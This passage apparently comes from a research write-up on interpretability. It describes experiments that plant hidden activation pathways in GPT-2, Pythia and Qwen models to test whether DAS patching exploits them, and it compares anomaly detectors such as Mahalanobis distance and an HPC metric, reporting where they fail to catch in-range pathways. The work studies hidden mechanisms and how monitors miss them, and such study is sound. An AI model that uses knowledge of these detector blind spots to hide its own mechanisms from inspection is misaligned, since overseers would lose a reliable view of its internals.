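Here *x* is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly larger than the highest value of *u* · *x* on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of these prompts and becomes active only when a patch raises *u* · *x* above *b*. Liu and Chen could run each patch with the pathways on and off. A successful patch counts as using the wrong mechanism if the answer changes back when the pathways are off.

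Liu and Chen built four versions. The first adds new units that act directly on the answer, the second acts through one existing neuron, and the third acts through 64 existing neurons. They call these three unit-visible because individual units leave their usual range. The fourth acts through 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

They then trained DAS on models that contained the pathways. A success is pathway-dominated if the pathway supplies more than half of the final preference for the chosen answer. These are the pathway-dominated shares of DAS successes for the three unit-visible versions:

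| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

High accuracy therefore gives no evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier route is available. But these percentages don't estimate how often hidden routes occur in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the planted routes easy to exploit. Pushing a unit one standard deviation too far changed the logit difference by about 3, while the prompts only needed a natural logit difference above 1.

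DAS could use a planted pathway even without training on a model that had one. Liu and Chen also trained directions on the unmodified models and then applied them with the pathways present, at up to four times the normal strength. On the gender task, 31–77% of the successes with the unit-visible versions were pathway-dominated.

They also tested restricted DAS, which could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the 32 directions in which the states varied most. On gender in GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12–26% of prompts with the unit-visible pathways, and every success was pathway-dominated. On agreement in the Pythia models, only 20–51% of successes were pathway-dominated, so some of the information about number probably lay outside the excluded directions.

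In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then added a penalty for later MLP states that differed from natural ones. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of ordinary DAS successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, 92–100% of the successes that remained under the penalty were still pathway-dominated.

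### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen tested whether a patch that uses a hidden pathway leaves an unusual state at the patched site. They used two measures, the distance to the nearest natural state and local PCA, which measures the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success is ranked as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where chance is 0.5.

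On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so patches that used the wrong mechanism tended to look more natural than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal route often takes a larger one.

Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks. Nadaf (2026) uses this distance in *reward-lens*, a library for studying reward models (the models that score responses during training). The library flags unusual patches by their distance and labels them pernicious if their effect is large. Liu and Chen's results are a reason to treat such labels with caution, although Liu and Chen did not test reward models.

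Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch. It records the usual range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, using natural runs with the same answer. It then repeats the patched run, forces every neuron to stay within its range, and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\text{preference lost when neurons stay in range}}{\text{typical preference on natural prompts}}$$

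A negative loss counts as 0. A second version first moves each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to similar natural activity, which can also remove unusual combinations. The average AUROC scores on the gender task were:

| Model | Local PCA at the site, unit-visible | HPC, unit-visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
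| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

With agreement included, HPC scored 0.82–1.00 on unit-visible pathways, but these pathways suit the test unusually well. When the pathway consists of new silent units, keeping them in their usual range means switching them off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways are a better test of whether HPC would work on an unknown pathway, and no version detected them reliably in every model.

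The results are also less stable than the averages suggest. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results across configurations, HPC scored only 0.68–0.77 on unit-visible pathways. Repeating one configuration on a different GPU reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the HPC score from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models, where nobody knows the correct label. They called a success suspect if out-of-range activity contributed more than the size of a typical natural preference. For whole-state patching, differences between averages, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

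Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of its successes on agreement were suspect, with 49 of 154 when it had to avoid the ordinary DAS direction and one of the directions with the most variation, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid the ordinary DAS direction and four of them. On gender, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of the suspect successes occurred at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state patching produced no suspect cases. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes was suspect when restricted DAS had to avoid the ordinary DAS direction and one of the directions with the most variation.

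The Qwen cases may not be real hidden pathways, because forcing neurons back into range can change how later layers respond, which may exaggerate how much the answer depended on those neurons. The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence, because in the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for unit-visible pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range ones.

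Liu and Chen found almost no suspect successes for ordinary DAS, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess at about 90% of sites in unmodified models. These findings are compatible because HPC covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss changes in attention, which accounted for more than half of the excess inside the network. HPC also requires a large effect, but DAS typically had only 4% of the total effect at sites where the whole state had no reliable positive effect. A direction can therefore pass HPC and still have a much larger effect than the model normally produces at that site.
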